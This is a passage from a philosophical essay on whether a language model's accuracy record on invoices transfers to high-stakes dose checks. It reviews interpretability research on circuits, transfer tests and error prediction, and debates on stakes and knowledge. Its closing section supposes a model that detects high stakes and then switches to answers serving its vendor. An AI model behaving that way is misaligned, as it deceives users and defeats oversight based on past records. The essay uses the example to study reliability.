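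Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization. If a network has several routes that would each work, a search that removes edges one by one keeps only some of them, and tiny differences between the prompts can determine which ones. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five sets were less likely to be accidents of this kind, and in the four larger models those edges alone recovered nearly all the accuracy of the full circuits. The researchers also found broad transfer in a smaller grammar experiment, where models chose between "is" and "are".

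The researchers also patched the model's activity at the final position with the activity from a second prompt. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is limited evidence for a single mechanism, because in three of the five models the patching worked best at the last layer, where the activity is close to being the answer itself. Two quite different procedures could produce an answer in the same form. The patching shows only that the last steps are the same, so the case for a single mechanism depends mainly on the transfer tests.

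Failing to find a difference is also informative only if the tests could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the later attention heads disrupted copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating the later MLP blocks did the reverse. This established that the two rules depended on different parts. The researchers then put these six models through the same procedure as the Pythia models. This time, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

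This positive control makes the main result much more credible, but the two routes were easy to separate because the researchers had designed the task that way and left out the models that mixed them. The control doesn't show that the same tests would detect two mechanisms that compete or share parts inside a large commercial model. The main experiment could also miss small differences, since it had a good chance of detecting only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. All 50 errors on the invoices together amount to half a percentage point, which is below that range.

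### Why overlap alone cannot decide

The experiments with transfer tests allow a direct check on whether overlap is a good guide.

| Circuits compared | Study | Overlap of edges | Result of the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying words from different bands, largest model | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | 0.37 | The specialised edges help all the sets |
| Copying and using a memorised table | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | 0.21 | The specialised edges help only their own rule |
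| Variants of one task | Rai and colleagues | 0.54 | Both circuits transfer |
| Variants of one task | Rai and colleagues | 0.55 | Only one transfers |
| Variants of one task | Rai and colleagues | 0.45 | Neither transfers |

No threshold classifies every row correctly. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 would both split the copying mechanism, and 0.4 would also group together the variants for which neither circuit transfers, which 0.5 would correctly separate. The figures come from different models, tasks and search methods, so we shouldn't expect one threshold to suit them all. But even within the experiment by Rai and colleagues, the typical overlap was almost the same whether both circuits transferred or only one did.

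Two outputs can also share components that do not explain the behavior being studied. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble those of people with a language disorder such as aphasia. The sets found on two tasks shared more heads than expected by chance. But the shared heads did not account for the effect, and only one of 18 sets produced the intended impairment on both tasks.

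A more basic problem is that a network may have no uniquely correct circuit for researchers to compare. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that made no errors. These circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each as a set of logic gates, all consistent with the circuit's activity. That makes about 45,500 explanations of the same network, and the researchers found no agreed criterion for choosing among them.

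Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2, which suggests that the result is not limited to toy networks. They searched for a set of edges that could do the missing-name task with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for using the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 0.04. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the network has many mechanisms for the task, and that these coexist in normal operation rather than serving as backups.

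Their results do not establish that the network normally relies on the second circuit, even though that circuit succeeds in isolation. When they removed the first circuit's edges and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly below chance for a choice between two names, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. The 96 edges the circuits share may be essential, or the second circuit may work only when the rest of the network is disabled. A search that can choose among more than 30,000 edges may find combinations that solve the task but play little part in how the network solves it.

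### A test of sameness

The company can do better by comparing what circuits do. Once it has also fixed the size of its circuits, it could compare invoice checks with dose checks as follows.

1. **Extract repeatedly.** Researchers find several circuits for the invoices, using a new sample each time, and several for the doses. The variation among the invoice circuits shows how much circuits differ when the task has stayed the same. They keep the edges that appear in most of the extractions.
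2. **Look for mixtures.** They divide the invoices into groups with similar attribution scores, find a circuit for each group and test whether the groups' circuits transfer to one another. They do the same for the doses.
3. **Transfer both ways.** They test the invoice circuits on doses and the dose circuits on invoices, keeping only the selected edges active.
4. **Exchange activations.** They move activity from a dose check into an invoice check at several points in the computation, and the reverse, to see whether the model uses it in the same way.
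5. **Run a positive control.** They apply the same procedure to two jobs that separate ablations have shown to depend on different parts of this model. If the procedure finds no difference there, its verdict on invoices and doses is worthless.

The second step is necessary because two mixtures of mechanisms can pass a transfer test. Suppose the model uses both A and B on invoices and on doses. Each search would find a circuit containing both, and each circuit would work on both jobs. The company might conclude that the 99.5% record on invoices applies to doses, although the model could use B for a tenth of the invoices and most of the doses.

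Rai and colleagues tried a version of this grouping, using only the pattern of scores for each example. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, it largely separated the two variants, with 87% to 100% of examples landing in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently better separated than those of random groups. The method can therefore suggest where to look for a mixture, but failing to find one is not good evidence that none exists.

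For the third step, suppose the dose circuits have a faithfulness of about 0.91 on doses, and repeated extractions differ by up to 0.04. An invoice circuit would then be as good as another dose circuit if it scored 0.88 on doses, but not if it scored 0.50. Keeping only the selected edges matters here. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a component if the search selected any one of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this to the edges shared by all five sets, measured accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, which would make an incomplete circuit appear to transfer well.

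Researchers can exchange quite specific activations. For example, an invoice lists 12 items at £20 each but gives the total as £270. The correct total is £240, so the model should reject it. Researchers then copy the activity that seems to represent the product in the dose check, where 15 × 18 = 270, into the corresponding place in the invoice check. If the model compares products with written figures the same way in both checks, it should now approve the invoice, and copying the activity for 240 into the dose check should make it reject the chart's correct figure of 270 mg.

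A successful exchange would test only the steps that come after it. The model might multiply for invoices but recall common doses from memory, and the exchange could still succeed if both procedures produced the number in the same form. To test the earlier steps, researchers would have to repeat the exchange at earlier points, for instance with the activity that represents the 15, and they can do that only where they know what the activity represents.

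Transfer has a similar weakness if a network contains several routes that could do the same job. The invoice circuit might be able to check doses even though the model normally uses another route to check them. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle whether their models contain such independent routes or whether the search finds different pieces of one mechanism. Lyons's test of unitariness would help here. If the model still checks doses after the invoice circuit is ablated, it has another way of checking them, even if the invoice circuit can also do so.

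If circuits transfer well in only one direction, the company has to judge whether the two outputs share a mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for the less common words got 92% of the more common words right, but circuits for the more common words got only 72% of the less common ones. By the strict standard that Rai and colleagues used, this might well count as a one-way transfer and suggest two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the circuits for less common words, and their other tests support this explanation. The company could extract circuits of several sizes and see whether the gap closes. If it doesn't, it is safer to treat the invoices and doses as separate, because a mistake would only mean extra checking.

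Passing every step would show that two outputs share a mechanism only at the chosen grain. The copying experiment compared edges between components, and didn't test whether the bands used different features or different positions in the text. If two languages use the same heads with different signals, they share a mechanism at one grain and not at another, and the test can't determine which grain matters. Craver similarly argued that convention partly determines where mechanisms begin and end. Lyons's processing parameters raise the same difficulty. In all five Pythia models, the prediction settled in a later layer when the word was less common. A word's frequency could therefore count as a processing parameter, or as a cause of one, in which case two outputs of the same circuit would still belong to different types.

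The test also compares groups of outputs, while the hospital wants to know about the next one. Even if dose checks pass as a group, this child's prescription might be an unusual case that the model handles differently. Rai and colleagues list assigning a new example to one of their groups as an open problem. One possible answer is to trace a circuit for each output, as Franco and colleagues do, since their method needs only a single run of the model. But a trace of one run shows which parts were active and what they responded to, and a transfer test can't be done on a single output.

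## Whether a shared mechanism is equally reliable on new inputs

Suppose the dose checks pass the transfer test, and the company concludes that mechanism A handles some of them and mechanism B the rest. The company still doesn't know how often the model will be right about doses. A was right on 99.9% of its invoices, but the record contains no prescriptions. The transfer test doesn't measure accuracy either, because a circuit that reproduced all of the network's mistakes about doses would be perfectly faithful to the network.

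Because every output comes from some mechanism, the formula that combined A and B for the invoices extends to a new range of inputs, D′, and any number of mechanisms:

R(model, D′) = sum over all mechanisms m of u(m, D′) × R(m, D′ₘ)

Here u(m, D′), the usage of m, is the share of the new inputs that m handles, and D′ₘ is the range of those inputs. If a model uses two paths together, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds 36 and 59, the pair counts as one mechanism.

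The equation is true by arithmetic, but using it requires figures for each mechanism's usage and reliability. Researchers could measure usage without knowing which doses were right, by running the model on a batch of prescriptions and tracing the mechanism behind each output. Reliability is harder to measure. The record contains the success rates of A and B on invoices, and applying those rates to prescriptions assumes that each mechanism does as well on its new inputs as on its old ones.

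Suppose the researchers find that A handles 70% of the prescriptions. The middle column below gives the company's prediction, and the last column gives one way it could fail.

| | Invoices | Prescriptions, as predicted | Prescriptions, as they turn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage of A | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Reliability of A | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Usage of B | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Reliability of B | 95.9% | 95.9% | 70% |
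| Whole model | 99.5% | 98.7% | 88.9% |

The model does 10.6 percentage points worse on prescriptions than on invoices. The change in usage accounts for 0.8 of those points, and the change in reliability, which the company had not expected, accounts for the other 9.8. Even if A handled every prescription, the model would make 30 errors in 1,000, whereas the company had expected one based on the invoices.

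We would expect B's fall to 70% if 30% of the doses were plausible but wrong. A's fall is more surprising, because A does the calculation.

### How a mechanism can become less reliable

A mechanism may follow a rule that gives right answers on familiar inputs but wrong ones on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using examples deliberately chosen to fit two rules equally well. One rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The other also requires them to nest properly, so it rejects ")(". All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. But when given 1,000 new strings with matching numbers and incorrect nesting, some models rejected most of them, while others accepted nearly all.

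If people wanted the model to track nesting, a model that counts goes from almost perfect on familiar strings to almost always wrong on new ones, though it counts in both cases. Testing it on any number of familiar strings would not have revealed the problem. Lyons's birdwatcher was in a similar position with the few species she misidentified.

A third group of models judged the new strings by the first symbol alone. They can't have done this with the familiar strings, because the rule would have got half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training and that the models suppress it on familiar inputs. In terms of the equation, this mechanism's usage was zero in the record and high on the new inputs, so there was no old success rate to carry over.

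A sound procedure can also fail because it receives the wrong numbers. Suppose a prescription gives the child's weight as 40 pounds, about 18 kilograms, and the model takes the 40 to be kilograms. A still multiplies and compares as well as before, but it multiplies 15 by 40, gets 600 and rejects the chart's correct figure of 270 mg.

The addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also depend on other parts of the model to determine what to add and what to do with the sum. When Anthropic's researchers asked for the value of (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards saying "9". Other features, which responded to signs that the calculation had another step, led it to use the 9 to reach 27. If those features failed, the model would give a wrong answer even though its sum was correct. The reuse of addition features in astronomy and accounting is evidence that the model uses them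 in those settings, but nobody counted how many of the resulting predictions were right.

Other activity in the network can also drown out a mechanism. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why a prompt's wording matters so much. When they asked one Llama model for the opposites of the same set of words, its accuracy varied up to fourfold with the wording. They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into words, names the task. For instance, when the model is asked for the capital of Japan, some heads produce "cities". Other heads then retrieve the answer.

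The researchers compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. When the model answered correctly, the two styles shared an average of 73% of the task-naming heads. When it failed, fewer of these heads were active, and their output was weaker. Sometimes a different task competed with the intended one. One prompt, meant to elicit the makers of products, paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea. Asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from *The Blues Brothers*, the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", apparently because the missile example also fits the task of naming a product's country. Yang and colleagues corrected some of the wrong answers, but not all, by strengthening the task-naming heads.

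A defender of the mechanism view could reply that the strength of these heads is a processing parameter. Under Lyons's rule, a run with a weak signal belongs to a different process type from a run with a strong one, so the successes of strong runs are not evidence about weak ones. This reply seems right, but it makes the record harder to use, since the company would have to compare signal strengths as well as circuits. The reply also doesn't help with the models that count parentheses, which may process new strings in exactly the same way as old ones.

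### Longer sums and reversed sums

Reliability can also fall because a task uses the same step more often, even if each use is as reliable as before. If a model gets each column of a sum right 99% of the time, and errors in different columns are independent, it will get 98% of two-column sums right but only 92% of eight-column sums.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found a pattern of this kind in Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion weights. Sun divided addition into 64 kinds of problem by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. For each kind, he scored every connection in the network by how much worse the model did without it. He treated two kinds of problem as having equivalent circuits if their scores put the connections in a similar order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.6.

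This produced about five families. Sums with a longer first number mostly fell into one family and sums with a longer second number into another, although the order doesn't change the answer. The model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, and in some cases reversing the numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy also dropped steeply at some boundaries between families, such as the step from adding two six-digit numbers to adding a six-digit and a seven-digit number.

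Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the numbers got longer, and Sun could fit the decline with formulas based on the number of smaller sums and their error rates. So sharing a circuit made the change in reliability predictable, even though reliability fell. This is probably the most promising result for the mechanism view. If a company knew that A multiplies and adds one line of an invoice at a time, it could estimate how A would do on invoices with 50 lines, even if the record contained none longer than 20.

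The families depend on the threshold Sun chose. There is one family at 0.4, and there are 64 as the threshold approaches 1. Sun tested only a few tasks and models, and the match between circuits and accuracy is a correlation.

His second experiment shows that using the same circuit on new inputs is a good sign only when those inputs require the same procedure as the old ones. Phi-1.5, another small model, had to evaluate logical expressions as true or false. Adding parentheses to an expression such as "not True" doesn't change its value, so a model could use the same circuit for both versions. Phi-1.5 used measurably different circuits for them, and adding parentheses cut its performance by 40%. But when the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the correct answer, so a good model should process the two versions differently. Phi-1.5 did so, and its accuracy held steady.

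### The same sums in digits and in words

Rewriting a sum from digits into words is a cleaner test, because the correct procedure stays the same. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from six families, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 2,000 problems. Each problem involved adding or subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits. The models were given every problem in four formats: digits ("44 + 22 ="), English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish words and Italian words.

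People who can do the sum in digits can generally do it in any language they know, but the models did much worse when the numbers were written as words. Their median score fell from 87.4% with digits to 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

To find out whether the models were using the same circuit, the researchers scored the MLP neurons at the last position of each prompt. A neuron's score was how much it contributed to the model's preference for its own answer to 44 + 22 over its own answer to 44 − 22. Most studies use the correct answer instead, but that would make a model that usually fails in Italian appear to use whatever circuit could have produced the right answer. The top 1% of neurons for each format counted as its circuit. The researchers also measured how strongly the model engaged the circuit for digits on each problem written in words.

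| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy (digits: 87.4%) | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Average overlap with the digit circuit | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
| Correlation between a model's overlap and its accuracy | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47, not significant |
| Models in which engagement significantly predicted correct answers | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Median correlation between engagement and a correct answer | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

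The circuit for digits therefore helped predict which formats were hardest, which models did best with English and Spanish, and which individual problems a model would get right. The last of these matters most to the hospital. The correlation is modest, at 0.38, and accounts for only about 14% of the variation in whether answers are correct.

De Varda and colleagues also checked the engagement scores by intervening on the neurons. While a model read 44 − 22, they gave the neurons in the digit circuit the activity they have for 44 + 22, and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its answer to the addition. The model tended to solve the problems where this shift was largest. That was true in 35 of the 38 combinations of model and format they tested, and statistically significant in 32. Intervening on random sets of neurons predicted success much less well.

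Two further checks on Llama-3.1-8B help to explain the result. When the researchers built the digit circuit only from problems the model got wrong, engagement with it predicted almost nothing about answers in words. When they chose problems so that the model was right 80% of the time in every format, the circuit from any format predicted success in all the others. So the digit circuit's advantage comes from models usually getting digit problems right. A company using this method would first need some checked outputs to find the circuit behind its model's successes.

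De Varda and colleagues trace the idea that one circuit can serve several behaviours to earlier work, including *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Nainani and colleagues (2024). Their own contribution was to use a circuit from one format to predict success and failure on individual problems in another.

### Why failure is easier to predict than success

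How strongly a model engaged the digit circuit predicted its failures much better than its successes. When it hardly engaged the circuit, its answer in words was almost always wrong. When it engaged the circuit strongly, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

The equation shows what this asymmetry is worth. Engagement is a matter of degree, but suppose we choose a cut-off and find that a model engages the circuit on a share e of the new problems. Let p be its success rate on those problems and q its success rate on the rest. Then:

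R(model, D′) = e × p + (1 − e) × q

Suppose e is 60% and q is 1%. The model's accuracy is 60.4% if it gets every problem right when it engages the circuit, and 0.4% if it gets all of those problems wrong. Knowing how often the model engages the circuit therefore limits how high its accuracy can be, but the accuracy could still be close to zero. Ruling that out requires measuring p by checking answers to the new problems.

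The ceiling is low only because q is low, since a sum has hundreds of possible answers and a model that doesn't calculate is rarely right by luck. An invoice check, by contrast, has only two possible verdicts, and B was right 95.9% of the time without calculating anything. If A handled 60% of the new invoices and B the rest, the model could in principle be right about all of them. The company would still have good reason to worry about B's outputs, but it couldn't assume they were wrong.

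Research on image classifiers has a similar asymmetry. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) prove that a classifier with perfect accuracy on every kind of picture must have circuits that stay similar for the same object and differ between objects. So if a classifier uses very different circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in cartoons, it isn't perfect. But the proof doesn't show that similar circuits lead to correct answers.

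Banerjee and colleagues assume that more accurate classifiers have better-matched circuits, and they test this experimentally. They trained 48 classifiers on three of four kinds of picture (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. A score based on circuits from the three training kinds ranked the classifiers in nearly the same order as their accuracy on the new kind, with a rank correlation of 0.88. On two larger collections of pictures, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79.

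This could help a hospital choose among several models, but even the best of them might not be good enough. The researchers warn that a high score is evidence of stable circuits, "not correctness on individual predictions". Ranking the classifiers by their accuracy on familiar pictures also worked fairly well, giving a correlation of 0.73 with their accuracy on the new ones.

### Whether simpler signals predict as well

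The mechanism view requires that circuits predict errors better than signals that are easier to obtain. One such signal is the model's uncertainty just before it answers. Researchers measure this by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many. Anyone who has those probabilities can calculate the entropy without finding a circuit.

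De Varda and colleagues compared the two signals and three other predictors on Llama-3.1-8B and estimated how much of the variation in correctness each explained.

| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement of the digit circuit | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

Entropy did about as well as engagement in English and clearly better in the other two languages. Engagement still added some information in all three, and it matched or beat two probes that the researchers had trained on 2,000 sums written in digits. But a company that only wanted to flag doubtful answers would do better to start with entropy.

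In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about mechanisms. They studied five tasks, including the missing-name task and one in which a model says whether a price lies between two limits. For the price task, researchers already knew which activity in the model represents the results of comparing the price with the limits. The new inputs differed in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as having a lira sign instead of a dollar sign.

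Their most successful method takes the activity that should represent the key intermediate result for a new input and puts it into several runs on familiar inputs that people have already checked. If those runs now give the answer that the model gave to the new input, the model probably computed the intermediate result in its usual way, and they count this as a sign that the answer is correct.

Huang and colleagues measured success by the chance that a correct output scores higher than an incorrect one. They report that the transplant method improved this measure by 13.84% on average over earlier methods, which included the model's own confidence. Their result may differ from the arithmetic study's because Huang and colleagues knew what the activity represented, while de Varda and colleagues knew only which neurons were important. The tasks also differed, so the two results don't directly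 conflict.

A good ranking does not give the hospital a success rate. A method could score every correct dose check above every incorrect one, and nobody could tell from the scores alone whether 60% or 99% of the checks were correct.

A feature inside a network can also predict how a model will handle new inputs without causing that behaviour. In the parentheses experiment, some attention heads tracked where the nesting went wrong in familiar strings, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. Li and colleagues then made all the heads in each model spread their attention evenly. Models with one type of these heads did worse on the new strings, as expected, but models with another type did better, so the second type had predicted the nesting rule while interfering with it. In a second experiment, 79 small language models turned statements into questions. An attention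 pattern again predicted which rule a model would follow, but removing the pattern had almost no effect on the model's behaviour.

Li and colleagues conclude that interpretability can aim to predict behaviour without identifying its causes, much as geneticists use correlations between traits. Prediction alone might be enough for a hospital. But then some evidence that internals predict errors doesn't support sorting outputs by mechanism, because the internals that predict errors may play no role in producing the right answer.

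In the same experiment, ablating the heads by spreading their attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. A part that seems unimportant when researchers ablate it during invoice checks could therefore matter for doses.

### What a guarantee would require

Sun compares his approach to formal verification, in which programmers prove that a program works for every permitted input without running it on each one. If we could do this for a network, we wouldn't need to infer its reliability on new inputs from its success rate on old ones. For the dose check, the proof would have to show that A's procedure is correct for every dose in the range, that the model uses A every time, that A receives the right numbers, and that nothing else in the network overrides its result.

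No experiment described here comes close to showing that a shared mechanism is equally reliable on new inputs. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they identified sets of neurons but did not work out what procedure those neurons carry out. They also say they have no theory of when the link between circuits and success should hold. They describe their results as statistical prediction, "admittedly far" from the formal guarantees that high-stakes use would ultimately require.

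Without a proof, the hospital has to measure A's reliability on prescriptions. In a sample of 300, A would handle only about 210, so even if it made no errors, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence only that A's error rate was below about 1.4%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, A's error rate on invoices, the hospital would need about 3,000 dose checks from A without an error. Because A handles 70% of the cases, the hospital would have to check nearly 4,300 prescriptions.

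## Carrying a record from low-stakes to high-stakes inputs

An error rate of 0.1% is good enough for most invoices, but for children's doses the hospital might accept no more than one wrong verdict in 100,000. The stakes of an output are the harm that would result if it were wrong, and high stakes are often why people want to rely on a record from other cases. Low-stakes cases are plentiful and mistakes on them do little harm, but a hospital can't let a model make mistakes about children's doses just to measure its error rate.

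Moving the model from invoices to doses can change four things.

| What changes | Example in the dose check | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Doses contain more decimal points than invoices | The range of inputs, D |
| The mechanism engaged | The model stops using A when a text mentions a child | The process type, T |
| A processing parameter | The model still uses A, but attends more sharply to the numbers | The process type, T |
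| The tolerated error rate | 1 in 100,000 instead of 3 in 1,000 | What people may do with an estimate of R(T, D) |

Only the mechanism and the processing parameter concern the process type. Harder numbers could lower a network's accuracy even if it couldn't distinguish doses from invoices, and the tolerated error rate depends on the hospital. The changes can also improve performance. If the word "child" makes the model attend more closely to the numbers, A may do better on doses than we would predict from its record.

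### How many errors the hospital can tolerate

People can work out a tolerance from two costs. Let c be the cost of having a person check an output, and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. If the person would catch every error, relying on the model without a check is cheaper on average when

error rate < c / L

Suppose a check costs £1.50. If a wrong invoice costs the company £500, it can tolerate an error rate of 0.3%, which matches the earlier 99.7% threshold. If the hospital uses the same model and a wrong dose costs £150,000 on average, it can tolerate an error rate of only 1 in 100,000.

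Mechanism A made 9 errors in 9,000 invoices, a rate of 100 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46 to 190. Suppose that, as the researchers hoped, A handles every dose check and is exactly as accurate on doses as on invoices. It would then make about 100 times as many errors as the hospital can tolerate, and about 46 times as many even at the favourable end of the interval. The hospital would therefore have to rule A out even though its invoice record carried over perfectly.

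A spotless record on the same number of invoices wouldn't have been enough either. If the true error rate is r and errors are independent, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still gives such a run a 5% chance is the one for which

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, then, n outputs without an error show that the error rate is no more than about 3/n. For 9,000 outputs that is 33 in 100,000. To get down to 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 dose checks from A without a mistake, and more if it found any.

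| Errors found | Dose checks needed to show a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 9 | 1,570,000 |

A good model could easily fail this test. If its true error rate were 1 in 200,000, half of what the hospital can tolerate, it would still make at least one error in 78% of tests with 300,000 cases. Collecting 300,000 of A's outputs would also take more than two years if the hospital issues 500 prescriptions a day and A handles 70% of them.

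The company could collect 300,000 invoices much sooner, which makes it tempting to count them towards the doses. But then nearly everything depends on the assumption that A does as well on doses as on invoices. Let d be the probability that this assumption is false, and r′ the error rate if it is:

expected error rate = (1 − d) × r + d × r′

Suppose r is zero and r′ is 3%, as in the earlier example where A did worse on prescriptions. The expected error rate stays below 1 in 100,000 only if d is less than 1 in 3,000, so the hospital would have to be about 99.97% sure that the record applied. Transfer tests don't provide nearly this much confidence. For example, the positive control in the word-copying study worked on all six of the small models tested, but a method that fails 39% of the time would still succeed on all six about one time in 20.

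### Whether stakes affect what people know

Some philosophers hold that the hospital and the company could have the same evidence about A, yet only the company would know that A's next output was right. Stanley argues in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* that whether someone knows something depends partly on how much is at stake for them. In his best-known example, Hannah and Sarah pass their bank on a Friday and see long queues. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks before. She knows that it will be open tomorrow if they can deposit their pay cheques at any time, but not if they have to cover an important bill by Saturday, although her memory is just as good in both cases.

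Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, give an argument for this kind of view:

1. To know something, a person needs a strong enough epistemic position to rely on it appropriately.
2. Whether a given position is strong enough can vary with the stakes, even if it is a position that allows for knowledge.
3. So whether a person knows something can vary with the stakes.

The second step assumes that people can know things without being certain of them. If knowledge required a probability of 1, it would always be strong enough to rely on. Fantl and McGrath would gladly give up the conclusion if they could defend that standard, but they don't know of a good defence, so they reluctantly accept the conclusion.

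Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne find the consequences of Fantl and McGrath's view bizarre. Suppose Jones doesn't know whether the bank is open on Saturday, and then hears that his son's birthday party is on Friday. Queueing on Friday is now a worse option, so it may make sense to take a chance on Saturday. Anderson and Hawthorne object that the news about the party would then give Jones knowledge that the bank will be open. Fantl and McGrath reply that he still can't use the Saturday opening as a reason for acting, so their view doesn't imply that he knows it. They admit that other odd cases remain, such as a traveller who knows that a train goes to Foxboro until she hears that she has an important interview there, but they think rival theories have odd cases too. For example, a politician's supporter who finds out that some damaging emails were forgeries immediately regains her knowledge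 of his honesty, which also seems too quick.

McGrath's *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?* examines a reply that accepts the link between knowledge and reasons for action but denies that knowledge varies with the stakes when the strength of someone's warrant stays the same. The hospital doesn't need to settle this, because both sides can agree that it shouldn't act on A's output without a check, though they disagree about whether to call the problem a lack of knowledge.

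Even the philosophers who tie knowledge to stakes treat the stakes as separate from the process that produced the belief. *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (Brown 2008) summarizes the view by listing evidence, the reliability of that process, and the stakes as separate factors. This is a good reason to drop "checking a figure where an error could kill" from the list of types that the dose check might belong to. If that were a type, and the hospital hired a second pharmacist who caught every wrong dose, an error by the model could no longer kill. The same text and the same activity in the network would then belong to a different type because of a hiring decision.

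Higher stakes don't always call for more reliability. Fantl and McGrath claim only that some differences in stakes affect whether someone knows something, and they deny that knowing always gets harder as stakes rise. The cost formula shows how this could happen. If a child needs a drug immediately, waiting for a pharmacist might cost £1,500 on average. If a wrong dose costs £150,000, the hospital should then tolerate an error rate of up to 1%.

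Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes. A similar distinction matters for a network. A prescription can describe a grave situation even when little depends on the network's output, because a pharmacist will check the dose anyway. The network can respond only to its input, which usually describes the situation but not how much depends on the output.

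### A switch that detects importance

A different model might have a part that estimates how much depends on the answer. When the stakes are low, the model works out the correct answer and gives it, but when they are high, it gives whichever answer benefits the company that sells it. All 10,000 outputs in its record concerned small sums, so they all came from the first process, and 99.9% of them were correct. That record doesn't show how the model would answer when large sums are at stake.

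Someone could type the model's outputs by the whole mechanism, including the switch and both branches. The next high-stakes output would then share a mechanism with the outputs in the record, and she would expect it to be right with a probability of 99.9%. If she typed outputs by the branch that ran, there would be no record for the self-serving branch. The second typing gives the safer verdict, but choosing it for that reason would repeat the mistake of the manager and the auditor, who picked a grain to suit the answer they wanted.

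One serious argument for the wider type is that ordinary algorithms contain branches too. In the school method of addition, a pupil carries a 1 if a column comes to ten or more. Adding 36 and 59 requires this step and adding 36 and 51 doesn't, but hardly anyone would say that the two sums come from different processes. A neural network has a huge number of small branches, since many of its neurons are active on some inputs and nearly inactive on others. If every branch made a new type, each type would end up with only one member.

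In Lyons's scheme, a belief's type includes every psychological process that was causally relevant to the belief. In his example, an uncle's belief in something he heard on television depends on processes for hearing the words, understanding them and accepting what other people say, and his fondness for the channel may be a processing parameter. For the imagined model, this rule includes the switch, because it selected the branch, and excludes the branch that didn't run, because it had no influence on the output. Low-stakes outputs then come from the switch and the honest branch, and high-stakes outputs from the switch and the self-serving one. Lyons mentions a possible case of this kind in human vision, where dim light might trigger signal-boosting routines that stay idle in good light.

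His test of unitariness supports the same conclusion. If researchers could destroy the self-serving branch without affecting the honest answers, that branch would be a separate mechanism from the one that produces those answers.

However, both reasons also seem to separate sums with a carry from sums without one. That may not be absurd, since carrying adds a chance of error, but it would waste evidence. We want a reason to separate the honest and self-serving branches that doesn't also separate the sums. Beebe's condition that two process tokens must solve the same information-processing problem to belong to the same type might provide one. The pupil is finding a sum whether or not she carries. The honest branch is also finding a sum, but the self-serving branch is finding a profitable answer.

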